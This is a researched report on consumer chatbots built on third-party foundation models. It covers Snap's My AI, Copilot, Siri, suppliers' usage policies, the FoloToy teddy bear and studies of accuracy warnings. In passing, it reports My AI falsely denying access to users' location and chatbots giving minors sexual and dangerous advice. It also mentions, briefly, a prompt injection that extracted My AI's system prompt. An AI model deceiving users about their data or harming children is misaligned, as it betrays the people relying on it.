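# Risk Disclosure and Safeguards in Consumer Chatbots Built on Third-Party Foundation Models

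## Who builds a consumer chatbot, and who controls which part

A consumer chatbot is a program that converses with the public in writing or speech. Most of those released since 2022 run on a large language model, a neural network that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce a likely continuation of a given text. A foundation model is one general enough to support many different products. Training a good one takes more money, data and specialised hardware than most companies have, so a company that wants a chatbot will often license a model from one of the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The model supplier is the company that trains the model and sells access to it. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, usually under its own name and in its own app.

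Snap released My AI, a chatbot inside its messaging app Snapchat, in February 2023. Papachristou (2023) reported in *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* that My AI used OpenAI's GPT technology and that Snap was advertising its "unique tone and personality". Snap shaped the chatbot's tone, while OpenAI supplied the technology that generated its sentences.

The two companies' software connects through an API (application programming interface). The operator's servers send text to the supplier's servers, which run the model and return a reply, usually within seconds. The model's weights normally stay with the supplier, so the operator pays to use a model it cannot inspect.

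The operator normally places a system prompt at the start of each block of text. It contains standing instructions that might give the chatbot a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid, and users rarely see it. In My AI's first months, users found that the chatbot denied having access to their location when it did have access, and Fortune (2023) reported that Snap seemed to have instructed it to answer that way. That may well be right, but a model with no instructions about location could also falsely deny having access, and users cannot tell from the reply which happened.

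### Why a fluent model states falsehoods

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. At the launch, Snap warned that My AI was "prone to hallucination and can be tricked into saying just about anything", as Papachristou reported.

The cause is how the model is trained. Software feeds the network a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software adjusts the weights to give the fragment that came next a higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and nothing in the process checks whether a passage is true. This hardly matters for the capital of France, because thousands of documents agree on it. But the birthday of a minor local politician may occur in one document or in none. A date is still the likely continuation of "she was born on", so the model will supply one. Because almost every document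 in the training data is grammatical and confident in tone, the model's prose stays fluent and confident even when it lacks the facts.

Suppliers then train the model further on graded answers, which can make matters worse. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so this grading favours answering every time, even when *p* is 0.05. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, answering scores better than "I don't know" only when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is a half with a penalty of one point and three quarters with a penalty of three. The supplier sets the penalty, and an operator that rents the finished model through an API has no control over it.

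The operator has cruder tools. It can use software to fetch documents and add them to the model's input before the model answers, and it can use the system prompt to instruct the model to express uncertainty. Both help somewhat, but Snap still warns on the privacy page for its chatbot, *My AI*, that replies may be "biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading" and that users should not rely on the chatbot's advice.

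### The path of one message

Take a fifteen-year-old who asks My AI what she should buy for a friend who has stopped speaking to her.

Her message goes first to Snap, which already has the age she gave, any short bio she wrote for the chatbot, and her location if she has turned on location sharing. Snap keeps what she sends and receives until she deletes it or closes her account. Her parents cannot read any of it, but if they use Family Center, Snap's parental controls, they can see whether she has chatted with My AI and can turn the feature off. Two states dispute what Snap has told users about location. Utah alleges that My AI collects location data even in Ghost Mode, the setting that hides a user's whereabouts from friends, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). West Virginia made a similar allegation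 in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). Neither state has proved its claims in court.

Snap's software then assembles the text for the model. In a typical product, this consists of the system prompt, any stored facts about the user, the recent turns of the conversation and, last, the new question. A language model by itself retains nothing between requests, so in the basic arrangement the operator's software resends the earlier conversation each time. The chatbot can feel to the girl like a friend who remembers her largely because the operator keeps a file and chooses what goes into it. The operator can rewrite the system prompt overnight for every user at once, without retraining the model. It can test the effect by running the same few hundred questions with the old and new wording.

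Because of how such products work, the text next passes through the API to the supplier's servers. The lawsuits centre on what Snap told its users about this transfer. Snap says on its privacy page that it shares information with "service providers and advertising partners", but does not name them there. Utah alleges that Snap does not clearly disclose OpenAI's role in the processing. According to Bot Mutiny, West Virginia's complaint contrasts the flow of children's conversations to OpenAI with a privacy policy stating that Snap did not share private communications with service providers.

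The supplier has nearly complete control over the next step, in which the model produces a reply. Only the supplier can change the weights. It can test the model for months before release with tools that no customer has, but without this operator's system prompt or users. The operator can choose among the available models and adjust a few settings, such as the randomness of the wording. The supplier also decides when to retire a model version, which can force the operator to move to a new one on which its carefully tuned system prompt works less well.

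Either the operator or the model's supplier can put filters before or after the model, including safety classifiers, which are separate models that check messages against a written policy. Everything-PR's *Snapchat My AI* (2023), a trade article updated in October 2026, reports that Snap added its own safety rules on top of OpenAI's model. A supplier can screen the same messages on its side of the API, and the operator may not know in detail what those filters catch.

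The reply reaches the girl's phone, possibly with an advertisement in it, because she asked about buying something. Snap's *Ads in My AI* explains that when the company detects commercial intent, it sends the query to outside advertising partners, along with the user's country, language, operating system type, IP address, and whether the user is under 18. West Virginia's complaint names Microsoft Advertising as a recipient. Snap's *Early Insights on My AI* describes using chats to refine the interest categories the company offers to advertisers. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, reads Snap's privacy policy as also allowing the company to use people's messages and the chatbot's replies to improve its AI models. By the time the girl reads the answer, her question about a broken friendship may have reached an operator, a model supplier and an advertising company, while her parents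 can learn only that a chat took place.

Outsiders can test the product only through the app. Reviewers for Common Sense Media's *My AI*, a risk rating by an American non-profit that advises families, set up accounts that simulated underage users. They easily got results similar to the chatbot's publicised failures, which included advice on sexual intimacy and on hiding beer. This is good evidence of what teenagers encounter in the app, but it doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. The same bad reply could come from a gap in OpenAI's training, a careless line in Snap's system prompt or a filter that let the text through, and only the companies have the records needed to identify the cause.

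### Which companies supply which products

Finding out whose model a product uses is harder than it should be, and the answer changes. Snapchat's My AI at first used only OpenAI's models. MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'* reported that Snap had then added Google's Gemini models, partly because they could interpret photographs. Nelson (2025), in *Snapchat's My AI*, a guide for parents, names both companies, but the trade article of October 2026 describes only OpenAI's models. Most likely, both companies still supply My AI, but only Snap could say how much it uses each.

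Microsoft has gone furthest in mixing suppliers. Its assistant, Copilot, relied on OpenAI for years. By September 2026, the version sold with Word and Excel offered both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with either the user or the software choosing between them, according to *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, by the technology blogger rquickenden (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a router that sends each task to OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Microsoft's own models. Microsoft had already begun replacing both partners' models with its own for some app features, as *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in July. The consumer app is harder to describe because Microsoft is gradually merging it into the business product (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform*, 2026). Routing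 complicates testing because two people who ask the same product the same question may get answers from different companies' models, and the mix of models may change within a month of a safety test.

Apple's arrangement for Siri falls between licensing a model and building one. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reports that the new version uses five models, which draw on the technology behind Gemini and which Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys, according to *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (MacDailyNews, 2026). Apple runs the models on the user's device or on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that by Apple's account does not store user data or share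 it with anyone, including Apple. The largest model runs on hardware in Google's data centres under the same guarantee, so Google never sees a conversation if the system works as Apple describes. Apple also supplies its own guardrail models for different languages and has native speakers test the system for failures.

| Product | Operator | Source of the model, late 2026 | Where the model runs or how the operator selects it |
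|---|---|---|---|
| My AI | Snap | OpenAI and, on the best evidence, Google | Snap does not publish the split on its privacy page |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | A router or the user picks a model for each task |
| Copilot consumer app | Microsoft | Originally OpenAI; current mix unclear | Microsoft is merging the app with the business product |
| Siri (new version) | Apple | Apple, with Google | On the device or on Private Cloud Compute |

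Tutoring apps and talking toys have also run on other companies' models. Khan Academy launched its tutor, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, and FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. The dates matter because companies can change models quickly, as Snap and Microsoft have.

### What each company knows

With ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app, the company that trained the model also runs the product, so one company holds all the relevant information and can change any layer. OpenAI, for example, writes ChatGPT's system prompt, receives the complaints and can retrain the model in response. This control does not make the product safe. Bot Mutiny notes that eight states have sued OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves.

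When a company builds a chatbot on a licensed model, the company and the model's developer know different things about the risks. OpenAI knows what went into its training data, which kinds of questions tend to produce bad answers, and how the current version differs from the last. But it can tell little about who is typing from the text it receives through the API. A novelist and a ninth-grader might ask about hiding the smell of alcohol in much the same words. Snap knows far more about the user. It has a stated age for each account, and Common Sense Media cites a figure that a fifth of the app's users are between 13 and 17. But Snap did not train the model, so it cannot remove a dangerous tendency from the weights and may learn of one only when a user or a journalist encounters it.

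Some of this gap is a matter of choice. An operator could attach an age band to every request, and a supplier could offer a stricter version of its model for those requests. Snap already passes an under-18 marker to its advertising partners, but it does not say on its privacy page or its advertising page whether it passes the same marker to the companies whose models write the replies. Because a supplier serves many operators, it may notice a pattern of misuse that no single operator could. It can also read the system prompts that arrive with the traffic, which will often reveal that a product is meant for children. But it has no direct authority over the operator's app, so it has to influence the app through the terms on which it sells access.

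## What model suppliers require of operators

An operator that signs up for a supplier's API accepts a contract on payment, data and liability, along with a usage policy that sets out what the model may do and with what safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. OpenAI has further rules in its *Service terms* (2026), its *Under 18 API Guidance* and a services agreement (May 2025 version). Google's rules for outside developers include the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March.

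These are standard terms. A customer as large as Snap may have negotiated its own, and OpenAI grants some partners "case-by-case exceptions" to its policies.

Some companies also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download under a licence. The table uses the Apache License 2.0, a common software licence that OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) | Apache License 2.0 |
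|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-identity notice | Required "at the beginning of each chat session or in the product interface" | No general rule; required for some synthetic speech | None in these terms | None |
| Accuracy warning to users | None | None; the operator is "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy | None; the operator chooses its own "factuality tools" | None |
| Users under 18 | Allowed, with added safeguards | Allowed, with "reasonable steps" to keep content safe, and parental consent | Barred from products "directed towards" or "likely to be accessed by" them | No rule |
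| Advice in high-risk fields | "A qualified person must meaningfully review" it first | No tailored advice that needs a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | No use "to provide medical advice" | No rule |
| Audit and termination | Periodic audits of operators serving minors; may suspend or terminate | May audit operators serving minors; may suspend, if necessary without notice | Logs prompts to detect violations; may review apps with looser safety settings | No audit; the copyright licence is "irrevocable" |

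None of these documents requires an operator to warn users that answers may be wrong. The suppliers warn the operator instead. Google tells developers that its services "may sometimes provide inaccurate or offensive content", and OpenAI's customers agree that they alone must judge whether the output is accurate enough for their purpose. The operator then decides what to tell the public, unless a statute or a negotiated contract specifies it. Under today's published terms, for example, Snap could run My AI without warning users about hallucination.

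### Anthropic's rules for consumer chatbots

Anthropic's disclosure rule covers every consumer chatbot or AI agent that communicates directly with outside users. The operator must tell those users that they are dealing with AI, not a human. A permanent line under the chat box would be enough, and the operator need not name Anthropic, Claude or the model. Anthropic also forbids using its models to convince people that they are talking to a human, except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. A companion chatbot can therefore have a human name and an invented childhood, as long as the operator displays the notice.

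OpenAI has no equivalent general rule. It bans deceit and impersonation, and it requires disclosure when an operator uses Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. In the May 2025 agreement, each side also promised not to make public statements about the relationship without the other's written permission. That clause may partly explain why outsiders find it hard to learn whose model a product uses.

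Anthropic is much stricter about what it calls high-risk AI recommendations. It lists eleven areas, including law, medicine, personal finance, housing and employment. A person with suitable training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one, must review each recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. The recipient must also be told that AI helped to produce it.

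Suppose a user with a sore throat asks a chatbot whether to take antibiotics left over from last year. The chatbot may explain what antibiotics do and how doctors usually treat a throat infection, because Anthropic exempts general information given "without applying it to the individual's circumstances". If it tells her to take two a day, it has recommended a treatment, and a qualified person should have read the message first. A chatbot that replies within seconds cannot wait for that review, so in practice the operator has to keep it to general information, mainly through the system prompt and filters, even though users keep asking for personal advice.

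The same distinction applies to conversations about mood. Anthropic exempts wellness content, such as tips on sleep and stress, but counts assessing or treating a mental health condition as medical. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to a miserable teenager probably falls under the exemption, but one that tells him he seems to have depression probably doesn't.

OpenAI's rule is looser than Anthropic's because it does not define the "appropriate involvement" of a professional. An operator might argue that a doctor who approved the system prompt was involved, which would not satisfy Anthropic's policy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". This year's version bans "building or offering AI tools" that provide it, so the rule now applies directly to operators. It also bars anyone from implying that the AI itself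 holds professional credentials. Google forbids medical advice through the Gemini API. For legal and financial questions, it tells developers not to rely on the output but does not require human review.

### Products for minors

Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults but lets other companies build products for children on the same models. It announced the new permission in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), citing tutoring and test preparation as possible benefits for younger users.

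Anthropic sets out the conditions in a separate document, *Guidelines for Organizations Serving Minors*. The company asks operators to add safeguards suited to their product, which may include age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and guidance for young users. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which operators should use, but it warns that such measures "are not infallible". Operators have to comply with child privacy law, such as the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and should state publicly that they comply.

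Anthropic's usage policy states that products serving minors "must comply" with the guidelines, but the guidelines describe most of the safeguards as things an operator "should" do. Anthropic promises periodic audits but doesn't say how often they take place or what an auditor examines. If an operator has a high rate of violations and lacks the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to add them, and may suspend the account if the operator refuses or the violations continue. An operator with few detected violations could apparently go without most of the safeguards for a long time.

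OpenAI also allows products for minors. Operators must take "reasonable steps" to keep content safe and suitable for the user's age. OpenAI suggests measures similar to Anthropic's: age-appropriate explanations of AI, filters, monitoring with a way to escalate dangerous conversations, and age assurance where it is legally required or appropriate for the product. It recommends its newest flagship models because they have its latest protections. OpenAI may audit operators, and those that cannot show compliance may receive a warning or, in serious or repeated cases, lose access.

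OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibited customers from sending it the personal information of children under 13. Customers may now do so if they first set up zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the text after processing it.

Google bars these products from the Gemini API altogether, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already contained the same rule. The ban covers any service that under-18s are "likely" to use, not only toys and school apps. Read literally, that includes Snapchat, which has many teenage users, yet Snapchat's My AI has used Gemini. This is probably because Snap buys the model through Google Cloud, where large companies can obtain Google's models under a different contract. The Gemini API terms do not govern direct use of Google Cloud, so the use of Gemini in a children's product does not prove that its maker has broken the rules.

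### What a supplier can detect

Suppliers inspect the text that reaches them through the API. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, combined with human review. Google stores prompts and replies from paying customers for a limited period to look for violations. It also collects IP addresses, the volume of text and the number of times its safety filters are triggered. Anthropic states in its *Child safety guidance for developers* that it also monitors API usage. With records like these, a supplier could notice an account that produces sexual content week after week.

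Much of what the policies require never passes through the API, though. The operator's app displays the notice that users are talking to an AI, any professional review of medical advice takes place at the operator, and an age label such as "ages 3 and up" may be printed only on the product's box. A supplier learns about these things if it audits the operator, tries the product or hears from someone who has.

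Zero data retention protects young children's privacy, but it makes later checks even harder because OpenAI has no stored conversations to review when a parent complains about a product for under-13s.

According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI required developers to submit their applications for review before release until October 2022, when it stopped making them wait for approval. In November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped registration entirely and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. This let in far more developers and left OpenAI without a list of those building products for children.

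### The FoloToy bear

In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland*, its fortieth toy-safety report. The group's researchers had talked to four toys with built-in chatbots, including Kumma, a GPT-4o teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy.

Kumma explained how to light a match and where to find dangerous objects in the home. AFP reported that when the researchers brought up "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's own sexual preferences. Because the researchers raised that subject themselves and some of the conversations lasted up to an hour, the test is good evidence of what the bear would say to a persistent questioner, which is bad enough for a toy, but weak evidence of how often a child would hear it.

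OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," its spokesperson Gaby Raila told the American broadcaster NPR, according to Michigan Public (2025). In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI added that its rules apply to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce them". But the suspension appears to have been prompted by PIRG, an outside group that had already published its findings on a shop-bought toy. OpenAI's own model had written the bear's replies, so the classifiers may have missed the conversations, or they may have flagged them and nobody acted.

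FoloToy withdrew its whole range, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*. American senators who later wrote about AI toys acknowledged that the company had suspended sales and taken "steps to address these issues", according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026). By mid-December the bear was on sale again. When PIRG retested it, it no longer gave the answers about matches and kink, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The episode changed the toy, but it is impossible to separate the effect of the suspension from that of the publicity.

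It is less clear whose model the bear then used. AFP found that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026, however, FoloToy was still claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, gives some possible explanations: FoloToy's claim may be false, the company may have opened a new account under another name, or it may be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case the claim would still be wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight.

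A new account would not have been hard to get. PIRG's researchers tried signing up as developers with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they meant to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under fifteen minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* names the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not prevent them from building the toy. The answers would at least give Anthropic a record to check against later traffic. R.J. Cross, who led the research, said that if she ran an AI company, she would want a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children.

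PIRG also found at least five toys that sellers claimed were using Gemini, despite Google's ban. Some of these claims may be false, and some makers may have bought access through Google Cloud, but Google could check its customer records more easily than anyone else.

A suspended company could also get around its ban by buying access from a reseller that passes requests on to OpenAI under the reseller's own account. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required services to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Ordinary apps that contain an OpenAI model need no such approval, so a toymaker can still launch without it.

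### Models that anyone can download

An API supplier can shut down a product in minutes, because every reply depends on the supplier's servers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this. The operator downloads a copy, runs it on its own or rented machines, and can train it further, which may weaken or remove the model's original safety training. The company doesn't see the conversations and has no account to close.

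The Apache licence also gives suppliers hardly anything to enforce. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and makes them "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of doing so. The main condition is that they pass on the licence and certain notices. Under OpenAI's service terms, when the company delivers software for customers to install on their own systems, any broader rights in a component's open-source licence override OpenAI's restrictions on that component.

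Some open-weight licences contain rules about use. Meta's policy for its Llama models, for example, forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine or law and requires operators to tell users about known dangers. To enforce these rules, Meta would have to discover that a product ran on Llama and then persuade a court, possibly in another country, to act against its maker. Meta may find this worthwhile against a large company, but the threat is remote for a small toymaker that can rename itself and be back on sale within a month.

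A supplier cannot suspend a customer it cannot identify. In November 2026, the BBC tested an AI plush toy sold for children as young as three, which answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. No one could establish who made the toy, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026). Shops can still stop selling such products. On 3 December, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon had begun removing many AI toys and was introducing safety checks for them, of a kind it might usually apply to fire extinguishers and life jackets.

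## Warnings about wrong answers: wording, placement and effect

Because the suppliers leave accuracy warnings to operators, the notices differ in position and frankness, and a single product may use several kinds.

| Notice | Who sees it, and when | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Anyone who opens them, mostly when signing up | The error rate and, in plain language, the subjects where errors do most harm |
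| First-use pop-up | Every new user, once, before the first message | The error rate, the risky subjects and often the supplier's name |
| Line under the chat box | Every user, all the time | The same things, for lack of room |
| Caveat inside an answer | A user whose question triggers it | How likely this answer is to be wrong |
| Source links | Users of chatbots that look things up, next to the answer | Whether the linked page supports the answer |
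| Repeated reminder | Users in long conversations, at intervals | Accuracy, since most of these reminders concern the chatbot's identity |

Suppose a man asks a chatbot he installed seven months ago whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. He last saw the pop-up when he installed it, and he probably never opened the terms. The line under the chat box is on his screen, but the same words were there when he asked for a pancake recipe, so he has little reason to pay them more attention now. Only a caveat in the answer or a link to a source can give him information about this particular question.

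Snap's wording for My AI has become calmer over time. At the launch in February 2023, the company asked subscribers to "be aware of its many deficiencies, and sorry in advance!", according to PhoneArena's *Snapchat users freak out when the "My AI" chatbot posts a video*. When Snap opened the chatbot to everyone that April, it called My AI "an experimental chatbot", Fox News reported. In a later notice, Snap describes generative AI as "a developing technology" and advises users not to share anything confidential. None of this wording mentions an error rate, a risky subject or the company whose model writes the answers.

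OpenAI's line for ChatGPT is shorter: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It at least includes an instruction, though users have to work out what counts as important and where to check it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, used this line in a trial described below. The ChatGPT home page photographed by the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026) had a different line at the bottom, under which users agree to the terms and conditions by sending a message.

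A chatbot's error rate varies so much with the subject that an accurate figure would be hard to state. A list of subjects the chatbot often gets wrong would be easier to write and probably more useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews eighteen studies of how people handle a chatbot's errors. It singles out one in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. The descriptions helped people catch the system's errors in three kinds of task.

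### Why an operator may prefer a weak warning

A strong warning makes the product less attractive. Soon after My AI's launch, software developer David An got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt through a prompt injection, a message worded to make a model set aside its instructions. Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* that Snap had told the model to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend" and to keep most answers to a sentence or two. A warning that an answer may be made up doesn't usually suit a friendly persona, and two sentences leave little room for one.

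Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that companies should make clear that a chatbot does not understand what it writes and is likely to give inaccurate answers. But such disclaimers could ruin the illusion of talking to a friend, so companies may have little commercial reason to post them. A Snap spokesperson told the same reporters that My AI "can occasionally produce incorrect answers", which is much milder wording than "prone to hallucination". Common Sense Media credits Snap for posting several warnings across the platform but objects that My AI describes itself as a virtual friend and talks like one.

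Some evidence suggests that warnings reduce customers' goodwill toward a company. In an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), participants rated ChatGPT's advice as less helpful when it came with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. Advertising can also undermine a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company posting the disclaimer also promotes the product, and that customers who hear that a tool is reliable may assume someone has already checked its answers. They give the example of DoNotPay, an American company that incurred a $193,000 penalty for marketing its chatbot as the equal of a human lawyer without evidence.

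A warning does not always hurt the seller. Some of the people interviewed for *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a 2021 study of medical advice, found an assistant more professional when it gave a disclaimer. One remarked that "real companies always have a disclaimer". Most of them also took it as a reminder not to follow the advice automatically. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a participant who became more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. An operator could be content with a notice that has this effect, since it makes the company look responsible without putting people off the product.

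### The decline of medical disclaimers

An operator might hope that the model will add its own caveat when a question is dangerous. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often this happens. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. In spring 2025 they sent every question three times to 17 language models from five suppliers. They searched the replies for any statement that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

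| Year of the model's release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers. The trend is clear, but its starting point is uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Suppliers also varied widely around the averages. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

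Even the older models often left out medical disclaimers where they might have mattered most. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers on drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models that interpret images, using 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The later figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four image models from 2025, still added a disclaimer for 68.8% of the X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average across the four models is roughly 10%, so the decline for images was probably real but much smaller than reported.

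An answer without a disclaimer can still be careful. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a reply that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance at once would have counted as having none, though it is surely more useful than "I am an AI". Some of the decline may come from models replacing statements about themselves with advice about what to do, but the study cannot show how much.

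The results matter for operators because the researchers sent the questions exactly as written through the suppliers' APIs. An operator that hasn't yet written a system prompt gets much the same behaviour. An operator that wants a caveat on questions about drugs has to ask the model for one or add it with its own software.

These models are now several generations old, and newer evidence is patchy. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, a 2026 study, reports that four chatbots frequently gave medical disclaimers when asked to recommend homeopathic remedies. But the disclaimers and refusals depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the complaint. They clustered around certain dates, apparently because the companies had changed their systems. The researchers could often get around the refusals. Homeopathy is a narrow and disputed subject, so the study doesn't show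 that disclaimers have returned for ordinary medical questions. It does suggest that two people with the same complaint may get different warnings because they asked in different weeks.

### Whether a general warning changes behaviour

Nearly all the research on accuracy warnings has tested adults. In the studies below, the only participants known to be minors are three teenagers whom one team interviewed.

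Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each written so that two diagnoses were plausible, and chose a diagnosis for each. They then received feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. Only a randomly chosen group saw the warning, displayed prominently with the feedback. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made no significant difference to whether the students took the advice. This is good evidence that the warning does little to lower trust in general, at least among people with medical training. But because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial cannot show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch an error.

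Users need warnings that make them reject mainly bad answers, because a warning can make people reject good answers too.

Bo and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two effects. They had 400 American crowdworkers answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each participant answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice correct about half the time. Some participants saw the advice unaltered, while others saw it with a closing sentence that began "Remember to verify this information", or with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

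The researchers then looked only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the chatbot's advice, because only those cases require a choice between the two. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If the chatbot were right in 100 of 200 such disagreements and wrong in the other 100, participants would decide as follows at the rates Bo and colleagues measured.

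| Form of the advice | Follow it when it is right (of 100) | Follow it when it is wrong (of 100) | Good decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 110 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 44 | 127 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52 | 38 | 114 |

Highlighting reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted from 56 to 38, but people also followed 14 fewer right answers, so they gained almost nothing overall. With the reminder, people accepted fewer wrong answers and followed more right ones than they did with highlighting.

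The harm from general distrust depends on how often the chatbot is right. Highlighting leads to 0.14 fewer good decisions per case of right advice and 0.18 more per case of wrong advice, so it helps only if the chatbot is right in less than about 56% of disagreements. If the chatbot were right in 180 of the 200 disagreements, people would make about 128 good decisions with plain advice and 106 with highlighting. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a more accurate chatbot, which they might not. Still, a warning that makes people generally suspicious may do more harm as models improve.

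The evidence that the reminder helps is weak. It improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, but the improvement was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, where *p* now means the probability of so large a difference arising by chance), and participants' final scores did not differ significantly between conditions. The improvement also didn't carry over to a second task, in which the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. There the reminder made them move less towards the chatbot's estimate, but they didn't become significantly better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

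The participants also could not follow the reminder, because they could not ask the chatbot follow-up questions and Bo and colleagues had asked them not to consult outside sources. If the reminder helped, it must have been by making them think again. That might work for a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, but it is less likely to help with a drug dose, which most people cannot work out by thinking harder.

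The whole session took about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, and suggest it may work best for new or occasional users. They mention a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. A teenager who sends a chatbot forty messages a day would see such a warning far more often than anyone in these experiments did.

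Blanchard and colleagues divide the process of catching a wrong answer into steps, which helps explain why the results are so mixed. A user first has to suspect that an answer may be wrong, then check it, and then change her decision if she finds an error. A general warning mainly affects the first step. They review an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements written by AI.

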